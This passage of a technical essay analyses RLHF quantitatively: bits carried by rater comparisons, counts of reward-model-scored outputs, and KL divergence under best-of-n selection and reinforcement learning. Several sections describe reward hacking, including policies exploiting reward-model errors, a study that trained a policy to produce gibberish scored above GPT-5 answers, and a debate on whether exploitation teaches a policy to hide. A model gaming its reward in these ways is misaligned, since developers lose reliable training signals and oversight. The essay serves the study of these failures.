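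Xing provides another check, using a task with a correct answer. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. A reward model therefore has to pool many answers to estimate the size of a preference.

The 0.36 bits is a ceiling only if all pairs are equally hard and all raters equally reliable. Raters would also reach 73% agreement if 46% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, and the average would then be 0.46 bits per comparison, or 23,000 bits for the whole set. Alternatively, 68% of the raters could be flawless while the others guessed, in which case a developer who could tell them apart would get an average of 0.68 bits per label. Neither extreme is realistic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)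 finds that the variation in annotators' answers within a theme forms a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model.

The hardest pairs need many labels. Xing derives a bound showing that if raters pick the better output only 55% of the time, it takes at least 81 labels to identify that output with at most a 5% chance of error.

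A label also carries less information when the developer could already have guessed the answer. If the majority answer to a pair is 90% certain beforehand, a rater from the invented pipeline adds about 0.14 bits instead of 0.36. A developer who chooses each comparison in light of earlier answers can avoid such pairs and learn more per label than by choosing at random. Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, prove that when people adjust a model with s parameters this way, the number of comparisons needed grows only as s · log(1/(δε)), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of missing it. This holds if the people always do better than guessing. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, measured the gain for a small language model.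 With 1,400 comparisons, their reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences when it had helped choose the pairs and 56.1% when the pairs were random. With 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. These results come from their best setting, the larger experiment was run only once, and another reward model supplied the labels in place of a human annotator.

### Rankings carry less than their pairs suggest

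Four outputs can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, rather than one bit for each of the six pairs. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a ranking of them carries at most about 18.5 bits, or roughly half a bit for each of the 36 pairs.

Each of InstructGPT's rankings covers about five outputs, so it carries at most 6.9 bits. The 33,207 rankings yield some 330,000 pairs but hold at most about 229,000 bits, before any allowance for noise. Multiplying the pairs by 0.36 bits gives about 118,000 bits, but this figure is rough because the errors aren't independent. A contractor who misjudges one output gets several of its pairs wrong at once.

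Picking the best of four outputs carries at most two bits, because there are four possible answers. The 60,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected for summarization therefore hold at most 120,000 bits, although they yield 180,000 pairs. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) gives a simple bound that allows for noise. If a rater gives a considered answer with probability α and otherwise picks at random among m options, the answer carries at most α · log₂ m bits. Agreement of 73% on pairs corresponds to an α of 0.68, which would limit a best-of-four choice to about 1.4 bits.

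### Errors that all raters share

The formula measures how well a rater matches the majority, which can be wrong. When every rater makes the same mistake, the formula counts their agreement as information. This is the right treatment for a query budget, because the optimizer is searching for what raters approve of.

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices can learn that web addresses raise approval, and the policy can then add them wherever they fit. Random slips, such as a rater sometimes clicking the wrong button, don't teach the policy anything because they favour no particular kind of output.

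Training on many raters tends to remove individual raters' mistakes and keep the preferences they share. Bai and colleagues trained their largest reward model only on crowdworkers' judgments, but in a sample of about 320 comparisons it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

A shared bias can also leave no trace in the reward model's fit. Xing considers raters who have a fixed liking for some feature, such as a familiar format, on top of their considered view of quality. If the liking adds the same bonus b to an output in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly with the score

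r = β · R + b

where R is the output's considered value and β is how much attention raters pay to it. The bonus becomes part of the learned reward. When it exceeds the attended difference in quality, the worse output gets the higher score. Nothing in the raters' choices reveals that this has happened.

The preferences raters share also depend on whom the developer hired. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts agreed with each other. Measuring agreement within each group would not reveal these conflicts.

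The formula assumes that raters answer independently, but sometimes they agree because they have talked. The researchers in the summarization project agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. The formula would give 0.83 bits for that rate, even though the second answer mostly repeats the first after a discussion.

### Whether few bits mean little optimization

The invented pipeline's 18,000 bits would fill about 2,250 characters of plain text, less than a page. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward function built from a message of k bits can contain at most k bits about what people really want. Apart from what it learned in pretraining, the reward model can therefore contain at most 18,000 bits about these raters. This limit doesn't necessarily stop it from pushing the policy far.

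In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked, more generally, whether a system that observes N more bits about its surroundings can perform at most N more bits of optimization. To measure optimization, he imagined giving the system a random goal and asked how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome.

His simplest example supports the conjecture. A display shows 0 if the system's choice matches a hidden coin flip and 1 if it doesn't. A system that can't see the coin has no influence over the display, because 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever it chooses. A system that sees the coin can make the display show either number, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of optimization.

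Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on a commenter's attempts. The system submits a million-bit message and a guess at a 50-bit password. The outcome is a copy of the message if the guess is right and all zeros otherwise. Without the password, the system guesses right about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. After observing the 50-bit password, it controls all million bits of the outcome.

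A later reply studied the problem in a toy world, a string of bits whose laws never destroy information. It also found no limit on how much optimization one bit can allow, but it added that the password is useful only because the lock already exists and the system knows how it works. Written out in full, that knowledge takes more bits than the optimization it allows, though a regular rule such as "copy every bit" has a much shorter description.

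Before any rater answers, pretraining has taught the model to write in many languages and styles, so the comparisons only have to show which of them raters like. Suppose raters prefer answers in French, which the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. At the invented pipeline's noise level, a dozen comparisons between a French and an English answer carry at most 4.4 bits, and their majority would point to French more than 99 times in 100. A policy that then always answers in French has moved 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) from the reference policy on every prompt.

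The 18,000 bits therefore measure what the developer learned about the raters, not how much that information changed the policy, so a limit on the nats needs a separate argument. Optimization doesn't require any information about people. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward function that is a neural network with random initial weights. It contains zero bits about human preferences, but a sufficiently capable agent could optimize for it as hard as for any other reward function.

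## Counting the outputs scored by the reward model

Once raters have finished their comparisons, a reward model can give the optimizer as many scores as the developer has computing time for. It can score outputs far faster than any team of raters could judge them. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days on the reinforcement learning run for their larger summarization policy, while their raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons.

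### What to count for each training method

Policy-gradient training is the usual form of step 3 in the pipeline, and each output that the policy writes and the reward model scores is one episode. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of this kind at the time. The count for such a run is

scored outputs = prompts × outputs per prompt × passes over the prompts

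The count grows in proportion to the number of passes over the prompts, because the policy writes new outputs each time it returns to a prompt. PPO may also train several times on one batch of outputs before it draws the next, but this reuses the existing scores and adds nothing to the count.

PPO treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as a separate step, but the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored only finished summaries. Their summaries ran to as many as 48 tokens, so counting steps instead of summaries could overstate the number of scored outputs by a factor of up to 48. When several reward models score the same output and the developer averages their scores, that still counts as one scored output.

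Newer algorithms often score a group of outputs for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, compares each output's score with its group's average. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to search for nonsense that reward models rate highly. Each update used 64 prompts with eight outputs each, for a total of 512 scored outputs. One pass over the paper's 10,000 prompts would produce 80,000 scored outputs.

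With best-of-n selection, the count is n times the number of prompts. Some developers train the policy on the winning outputs, a procedure usually called rejection sampling, and each further round adds another n per prompt. Others leave the policy unchanged and select the best of n outputs for each user request, so the count grows for as long as the product is in use.

Sometimes the reward model scores outputs before raters compare them. Bai and colleagues, for example, collected 54,000 comparisons of best-of-n outputs, with n most often 16. If both outputs in a pair were selected this way, each comparison at n = 16 required 32 scored outputs, and the whole stage required about 1.7 million. These outputs should be counted separately because their scores determined what raters saw and did not directly affect what the policy learned.

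Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, has a count of zero. It uses no separate reward model. In place of the score, it puts

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference policy and β a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. It then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the raters' choices by adjusting the policy itself, so that preferred outputs become more likely relative to rejected ones. Every training example is a comparison that a person (or an AI judge) has already made, and the policy's own new outputs play no part.

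Papers often report all of these as "samples". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 300,000 samples for a PPO run on summarization and 100,000 for DPO, which got worse with longer training. The 300,000 are scored outputs, but the 100,000 are training examples taken from comparisons, so they don't add to the count. Another method in the same experiments draws new outputs from the policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model, which resembles a new round of comparisons but involves no raters.

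### Scored outputs per comparison

The invented pipeline has 1,000,000 scored outputs and 50,000 comparisons, or 20 scored outputs per comparison. If the policy trained on the same 25,000 prompts that raters saw, it wrote 40 outputs for each. Those could come from 40 passes with one output per prompt, five passes with eight, or a single best-of-40 selection. All three give the same count but change the policy differently.

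In real projects, the ratio of scored outputs to comparisons depends on how long the developers ran the optimizer and how many labels they had. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 Reddit posts and held out about 5%, leaving about 117,000 for training. One pass with one summary per post gives 1.8 scored outputs per comparison, and a million episodes would take about eight and a half passes. Bai and colleagues had 506,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, so one pass gives about 3.1 per comparison.

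Within each column of the table, the run length is fixed and only the number of labels varies. The 300,000 column uses the length of the 2025 PPO run, and the other uses the invented pipeline's one million. Neither is the actual length of these projects' runs. The ratio is proportional to run length, so it can be scaled for a run of a different length.

| Labels | Comparisons | Ratio at 300,000 scored outputs | Ratio at 1,000,000 scored outputs |
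|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, by ranking | 33,207 | 9.0 | 30 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, by pair | about 330,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| *Llama 2* | over 1,000,000 | under 0.3 | under 1 |
| Invented pipeline | 50,000 | 6 | 20 |

*Llama 2* reports more than a million human comparisons, so its optimizer could use a million scored outputs and still have fewer outputs than human judgments. The common assumption that scored outputs far outnumber human judgments therefore doesn't hold for every pipeline. The two InstructGPT rows differ by a factor of ten because one counts rankings and the other counts pairs, so anyone quoting a ratio has to say which it uses.

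Pipelines with no human labels have no ratio. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a report on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judge grades the policy's answers to mathematics problems, so the optimizer gets graded answers without any queries to raters.

### Whether the scores say anything new about the raters

The argument for counting scored outputs as queries is that the reward model stands in for the raters. Within the training loop, the only difference between the model's score and a person's rating is that the score arrives faster.

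The opposing argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If B depends on A, and you compute C from B without looking at A again, then C can't contain more information about A than B does. Suppose a friend tastes two soups and writes down which she liked better. You can feed her note to a program that predicts her opinion of a thousand other soups, but all the predictions together contain no more information about her taste than the note and what you already knew about soup.

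In RLHF, A is what the raters like, written here as V. The reward model's scores, S, come from the comparisons, D, and from the text on which the model was pretrained, W. Writing I(V; S) for the number of bits that S reveals about V, the inequality gives

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; W) + I(V; D | W)

The last term is the information the comparisons add for someone who already has the pretraining text. For the invented pipeline, the estimate based on agreement between raters puts it at no more than about 18,000 bits, however many outputs the reward model scores.

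The other term, I(V; W), has no such ceiling and requires no paid ratings. Pretraining text is full of people praising, correcting and complaining about what other people wrote. Results from Stiennon and colleagues suggest how much this kind of knowledge matters. They trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8, roughly as much as tripling the comparisons would. Pretraining can't explain the whole difference, because a larger model also fits the labels better, but all of these models started from pretrained ones, and the larger ones had absorbed more.

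Their other tests fit this reading. The comparisons used to train the reward model were all of Reddit summaries, yet on summaries of news articles its 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It probably did not learn who did what to whom from the comparisons.

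However, pretrained knowledge doesn't rank outputs by itself. Stiennon and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by the probability that a model trained only on example summaries gave it. On pairs written by their optimized policies, this measure agreed with raters no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. This is only one crude way to use pretrained knowledge, but the result suggests that labels are needed to identify which part of that knowledge is relevant.

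The inequality therefore shows that the reward model's scores are not queries to raters. But it only concerns information, and an optimizer can lack other things.

### What scoring adds

A trained reward model's parameters fix the score of every possible output, but nobody can read off from them which outputs score highest. The optimizer has to search, just as a chess player has to search for the best move even though the rules and the position determine it. Each scored output gives the optimizer a little more information about where the high scores are.

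Some of those high points are outputs that raters would love, and others are mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early reward model, loosening the KL penalty step by step. Light optimization gave summaries that raters liked better. With more optimization, raters' preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. In the mathematics experiments with an AI judge, the judge's reward likewise rose throughout, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then declined.

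Zhang and colleagues found such mistakes in a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave strings of random tokens an average score of −3.42 and answers written by GPT-5 +17.48, which suggests that it can tell prose from noise. The researchers then trained a policy on the scores alone, scrambling its sentences into nonsense before the reward model scored them. With one kind of scrambling, the average rose to +43.78, and all 800 nonsense responses in the evaluation outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random sampling would practically never have found these strings, but this training found them without any new information about people.

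This attack had favourable conditions, since Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and no ordinary pipeline scrambles its outputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison closer to normal practice. It used a synthetic setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and counted an attack as successful when the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the gold model scored lower. A policy optimized for three times longer than was best for it succeeded on about 8% of training prompts. A policy trained to find responses that one reward model scored high and another scored low succeeded on 99%. Ordinary optimization does find reward model errors, but much less often than a deliberate search, and a count of scored outputs doesn't show which of the two was used.

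The benefit of scoring more outputs also depends on the quality of the scorer. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n selection with their reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE contains no information about these raters' preferences. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level under ROUGE, so the same number of scored outputs gained less approval. This is a practical reason to report scored outputs next to the comparisons and never add the two together. The comparisons limit how well the reward model can capture the raters' preferences, and the scored outputs show how thoroughly the optimizer searched using that model.

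### When raters judge the optimized outputs

The inequality holds as long as nobody consults the raters again. When the developer sends them outputs of the optimized policy, each comparison is a new query that yields its own fraction of a bit, and the last optimization run determines what the query is about. Suppose the reward model overrates answers with long lists of sources. A random sample of the old policy's outputs might have contained a handful of such lists. After 200,000 scored outputs, the policy produces them so often that nearly every pair shown to the raters contains one, so the new comparisons test the reward model's error.

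These comparisons are valuable because of the outputs they cover. They carry fewer bits than early comparisons, since raters agree less on two outputs of the same good policy than on an early, uneven pair. If raters share the reward model's mistake, though, the new round only confirms it.

A query budget is more useful if it also includes the number of outputs the reward model has scored since raters last compared any. The hypothetical pipeline can collect all 50,000 comparisons in one batch and then score a million outputs, or it can work in five rounds, each with 10,000 comparisons and 200,000 scored outputs. Both versions score 20 outputs per comparison, but the optimizer relies on the reward model for a million outputs without new comparisons in the first version, and for at most 200,000 in the second. These counts don't measure how much the extra rounds increase raters' approval.

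### Is an exploitable reward model only a matter of sample efficiency?

If rounds repair the reward model's errors, then perhaps their only effect is that more comparisons are needed. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and a commenter he addresses as Ryan debated this in 2023, in the comments under two FAR.AI posts. The exchange began under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, whose table of alignment methods rates the risk of exploitation in RLHF as high. The concern is that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

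Ryan argued that RLHF with regular human feedback does not need a robust reward model. When the policy exploits an error in the reward model, raters see and reject the resulting outputs, and the retrained reward model no longer has that error, though it will have others. The reward model has to be right only about outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, and only until the next round of feedback. Each round lets the developer optimize a little further. Poor robustness therefore amounts to poor sample efficiency, because the developer needs more comparisons for the same result. Ryan expected the number of comparisons needed to fall, because larger models seemed to need fewer labels and companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce it.

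Gleave accepted most of this mechanism but disputed how many comparisons it needs. If one correction fixes a whole family of errors, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of families. If nearly every exploit needs its own correction, the number can grow exponentially. With 20 features that an output may or may not have, the first case needs about 20 corrections and the second about a million, one for each combination. The invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons are far more than the first case needs but less than 5% of what the second needs. Gleave added that models were still vulnerable after years of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, and he saw no reason RLHF's accidental version should do better.

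They also disagreed about what the extra optimization is for. Gleave thought RLHF worked well at the time because it mostly had to find behaviour the pretrained model already had. He thought teaching a model to do something no human in its training data could do would take far more reinforcement learning steps. Developers couldn't collect fresh comparisons fast enough to keep up, so they would rely on the reward model and the policy would exploit it. Ryan replied that developers can keep collecting human data during training, as they already do. He also doubted Gleave's premise, because a model that predicts people's writing well enough may already have abilities beyond theirs.

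Gleave's central concern, which a count of comparisons would not capture, was that the reward model might reward bad behaviour for a while before raters notice. Training would then have strengthened some part of the policy that works against its developers, and it is unclear whether the later correction removes that part or trains it to hide better. Ryan thought that learning and then unlearning a series of odd tricks would hardly affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

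The second round took place under a later post by Gleave, McLean and colleagues, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). By then Gleave mostly agreed that for plain RLHF with repeated feedback, the problem is sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, the process fails to settle and the policy moves from one exploit to the next, which makes it useless but probably not dangerous. He still maintained that sample efficiency might already be bad, and far worse for some tasks than others, and that the argument fails where outputs are too complex for raters to judge, because the raters then can't correct the policy.

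In later experiments, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 corrective pairs to the reward model's training data in each round, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. Ordinary RLHF against the repaired reward models could then run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit them. This looks like a case in which a small number of corrections is enough because they generalize. The corrections needed no raters, because every attacking response was automatically labeled the worse one. These labels relied on the assumption that an odd response on which reward models disagree is probably bad, which was usually true in their synthetic tests. But the repaired models had withstood only the attack they were trained against.

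The gibberish results don't refute Ryan's position either, since he asked for accuracy only near the current policy, and a policy under a KL penalty is unlikely to produce scrambled text. The improvement with model size that Stiennon and colleagues measured is also some evidence for his position, though they measured it on ordinary comparisons and not on outputs optimized to the reward model's limits. None of these experiments tests whether a policy that exploited its reward model during training retains any effect of this after the correction. If it does, two pipelines with equal numbers of comparisons could end up with different policies because one let the optimizer run longer between rounds.

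Ryan suggested that DPO should avoid the problem altogether because it has no reward model. Gleave noted that DPO derives from the same objective as ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty. He suspected that the exploitation was still present but implicit, though he wasn't confident. A DPO run has zero scored outputs, but if he is right, it could still push a policy into the raters' blind spots and the gaps in their labels.

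## Measuring optimization in nats with best-of-n selection

PPO and DPO can be compared by their KL divergence from the reference policy, because both change how likely the policy is to give each output. Counting scored outputs doesn't allow this comparison, since a DPO run has none. A figure like 10 nats is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the best. This procedure is easy to picture, and its divergence has a short formula.

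### From a share of outputs to nats

If a policy gives only outputs from a favoured set that makes up a share q of what the reference policy produces, each of those outputs becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the policy's divergence from the reference is ln(1/q), or −ln q. Halving the share adds 0.69 nats, whether it falls from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%. Ten nats is a little over 14 halvings.

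Best-of-n also favours high-scoring outputs, but it has no sharp boundary. Its divergence follows in five steps.

1. Give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower under the reward model. One random draw is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of u is 1 everywhere.
2. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do. The chance of this is uⁿ.
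3. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). The density was 1 before selection, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output with rank u. Best-of-4 makes a top-ranked output four times as likely and a median one half as likely.
4. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the winners' average of ln u).
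5. That last average is the integral of ln u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n.

The result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping only the top 1/n of outputs would take ln n nats of optimization, almost one nat more than best-of-n when n is large. Best-of-n takes less because its draws can all miss the top 1/n, which happens about 37% of the time when n is large.

The table includes n = 40 because the hypothetical pipeline scores a million outputs, enough for best-of-40 selection on each of its 25,000 prompts. The last column gives the chance that the reward model scores the selected output above a fresh output from the reference policy.

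| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of beating a fresh output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 40 | 2.71 | 98% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The formula measures the strength of selection and doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so best-of-64 applies 3.17 nats of optimization even if the scores are meaningless.

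### When the formula is only an upper bound

This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the true value can be far lower. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n picks the better output unless all n draws are the worse one, so as n grows the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats.

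The derivation assumes that ranks are continuous and that no single output has a noticeable probability. Repeated outputs break this assumption because drawing the same answer twice adds no new option. If a chatbot already gives a stock refusal 30% of the time and the reward model ranks that refusal highest, the divergence levels off at ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, however large n becomes. Ties have a similar effect. If the reward model gave every output the same score, best-of-n selection would leave the policy unchanged.

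Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 64, with no output more likely than one in 100,000, the error is at most about 0.08 nats. The same bound at n = 60,000 requires that no output be more likely than about one in 90 billion. Long answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers never do.

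For short answers, they give a bound based on the reference policy's probability p for the winning output. The output can't win unless it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The log ratio is therefore at most

ln( (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p )

and averaging this over winners gives an upper bound on the divergence. For long answers it is too high by up to one nat, so they propose a refined estimator that removes this excess. In their numerical tests it stays close to the true value, although they have no proof that its average is never too low.

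### Converting nats to an equivalent n

For large n, the fraction (n − 1)/n is almost 1, so the formula can be turned around:

equivalent n ≈ e^(nats + 1)

Ten nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples per prompt, and each further nat multiplies that number by 2.7, so twenty nats would need about 1.3 billion. The shortcut is poor for very small n, since it gives n = 5.1 for the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, but for best-of-64 it is off by only one.

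The invented pipeline shows why developers use reinforcement learning for larger amounts of optimization. Reaching 10 nats by selection would take 60,000 scored outputs for each of the 25,000 prompts, or 1.5 billion in total. The pipeline reached 10 nats with one million, which would have given only 2.7 nats if used for best-of-40 selection. Reinforcement learning needs fewer scored outputs because an update made on one prompt changes the policy's outputs on the others, and each update starts from the policy left by the last one. The number of scored outputs therefore determines the nats only if the developer selected among samples of an otherwise unchanged policy.

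### Using one pool of samples for every n

To measure how much selection helps, a researcher needs the average gold reward of the winners for many values of n. Running best-of-4 many times, then best-of-16 many times, and so on, wastes most of the samples. A 2022 OpenAI post on optimizing imperfect objectives explains a better estimator, which Nakano and colleagues had derived for their question-answering project.

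The researcher draws one pool of m outputs for a prompt and sorts them by reward-model score, with k = 1 for the worst and k = m for the best. Now consider every possible group of n outputs from the pool. The output at position k wins in exactly those groups where the other n − 1 members come from the k − 1 outputs below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, its share of the wins is

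weight of output k = C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

The best-of-n estimate is the weighted average of the gold rewards. Only the weights depend on n, so the same pool works for every n up to m.

Suppose the pool has four answers, with gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from lowest to highest reward-model score. The reward model has wrongly given the 0.4 answer the highest score.

| n | Weights, from worst to best score | Estimated gold reward |
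|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

Four judged answers are enough to show overoptimization, with the estimate rising and then falling as n grows. The estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches the pool size m, because it then depends on the few highest-scoring outputs, and on only one when n = m.

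For this reason researchers average over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold reward of the winning sample may not change smoothly as the number of samples grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists the winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored much higher with the reward model but had a gold reward of −0.34. By 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

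### Measuring the divergence of a trained policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning or DPO has no n to put into a formula, so the divergence has to be measured. The developer takes a sample of prompts, has the trained policy write a response to each, and runs both models over every response to get the probability that each gives to each token. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The log ratio for the response is therefore a sum:

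log ratio = Σ over tokens of [ ln π(token) − ln π₀(token) ]

Averaging the log ratio over the responses estimates the KL divergence. The average should include responses with a negative log ratio, which the trained policy still produces even though training made them less likely. The probabilities should be computed with the same sampling settings that produced the responses. If a developer samples at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but computes probabilities at the standard temperature, the result isn't the KL divergence for the policy at either temperature.

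Some training software and some papers report the average log ratio per token instead of the sum per response. A 200-token response with an average log ratio of 0.05 per token has a total of 10 nats. Mistaking 0.05 for the per-response figure would give an equivalent n of about 3 instead of 60,000. Converting a per-token figure requires the average response length, and two policies with equal per-token figures can differ greatly per response if one writes longer answers.

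Averaging over prompts can also hide large differences between them. If a policy hasn't changed on half of its prompts and has moved 20 nats on the other half, the average is 10 nats, which gives an equivalent n of 60,000. That n describes neither half, since the policy wasn't optimized at all on the first and was optimized far harder on the second.

The other common error is measuring the divergence in the wrong direction. If the responses come from the reference policy, the average of the same log ratio is the negative of KL(π₀ ‖ π). This reversed divergence measures how surprising the reference policy's outputs are under the new policy. For best-of-n, it equals n − 1 − ln n, which at n = 64 is about 59 nats, against 3.17 in the correct direction. It is much larger because it heavily penalizes the new policy for almost never giving the low-ranked outputs that the reference policy gives.

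The mistake is easy to make with DPO because the training data already contains responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) explains that developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses first. Those responses then behave like samples from the reference policy, so their average log ratio approximates the negative of the reversed divergence. This average falls during training even when the policy is improving.

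### How far reinforcement learning went before quality fell

In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The company noted that best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence, and hoped that better reward models and training would allow much larger ones. The 10-nat figure is a rule of thumb from one company's projects with models of the GPT-3 generation. The invented pipeline, also at 10 nats, would be about where the true objective began to fall in those projects.

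The same post warned that "not all nats are equal". At small divergences, best-of-n gains more reward per nat than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needs less compute to reach large divergences. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, measured how the two methods differ. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, holding out a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each one by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold reward as the policy diverged from its starting point.

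They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With the gold reward of the starting policy set to zero, the curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

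The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats, selection would give no benefit by 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Quality therefore declines more slowly after the peak with reinforcement learning, relative to the distance needed to reach the peak.

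The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, and the team chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no good formula for the reward model's own score, although it rose roughly in proportion to d.

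### Why the same number of nats can mean different things

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n only reweights what the reference policy already produces, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy left by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

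The team therefore warned against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect reward. For example, it might start opening its answers with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", which adds nats without raising the reward if the reward model scores both equally. A small, well-aimed change can have a large effect while adding few nats. When the team plotted the gold reward against the reward model's score instead of the divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between score and gold reward at first and reached a higher peak.

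Within one method, KL divergence was a good guide to where gold reward peaked. Two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, although the larger one started out better and gained less.

Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's reward-model score at a given KL divergence but left its gold reward unchanged. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it worked like stopping the run sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

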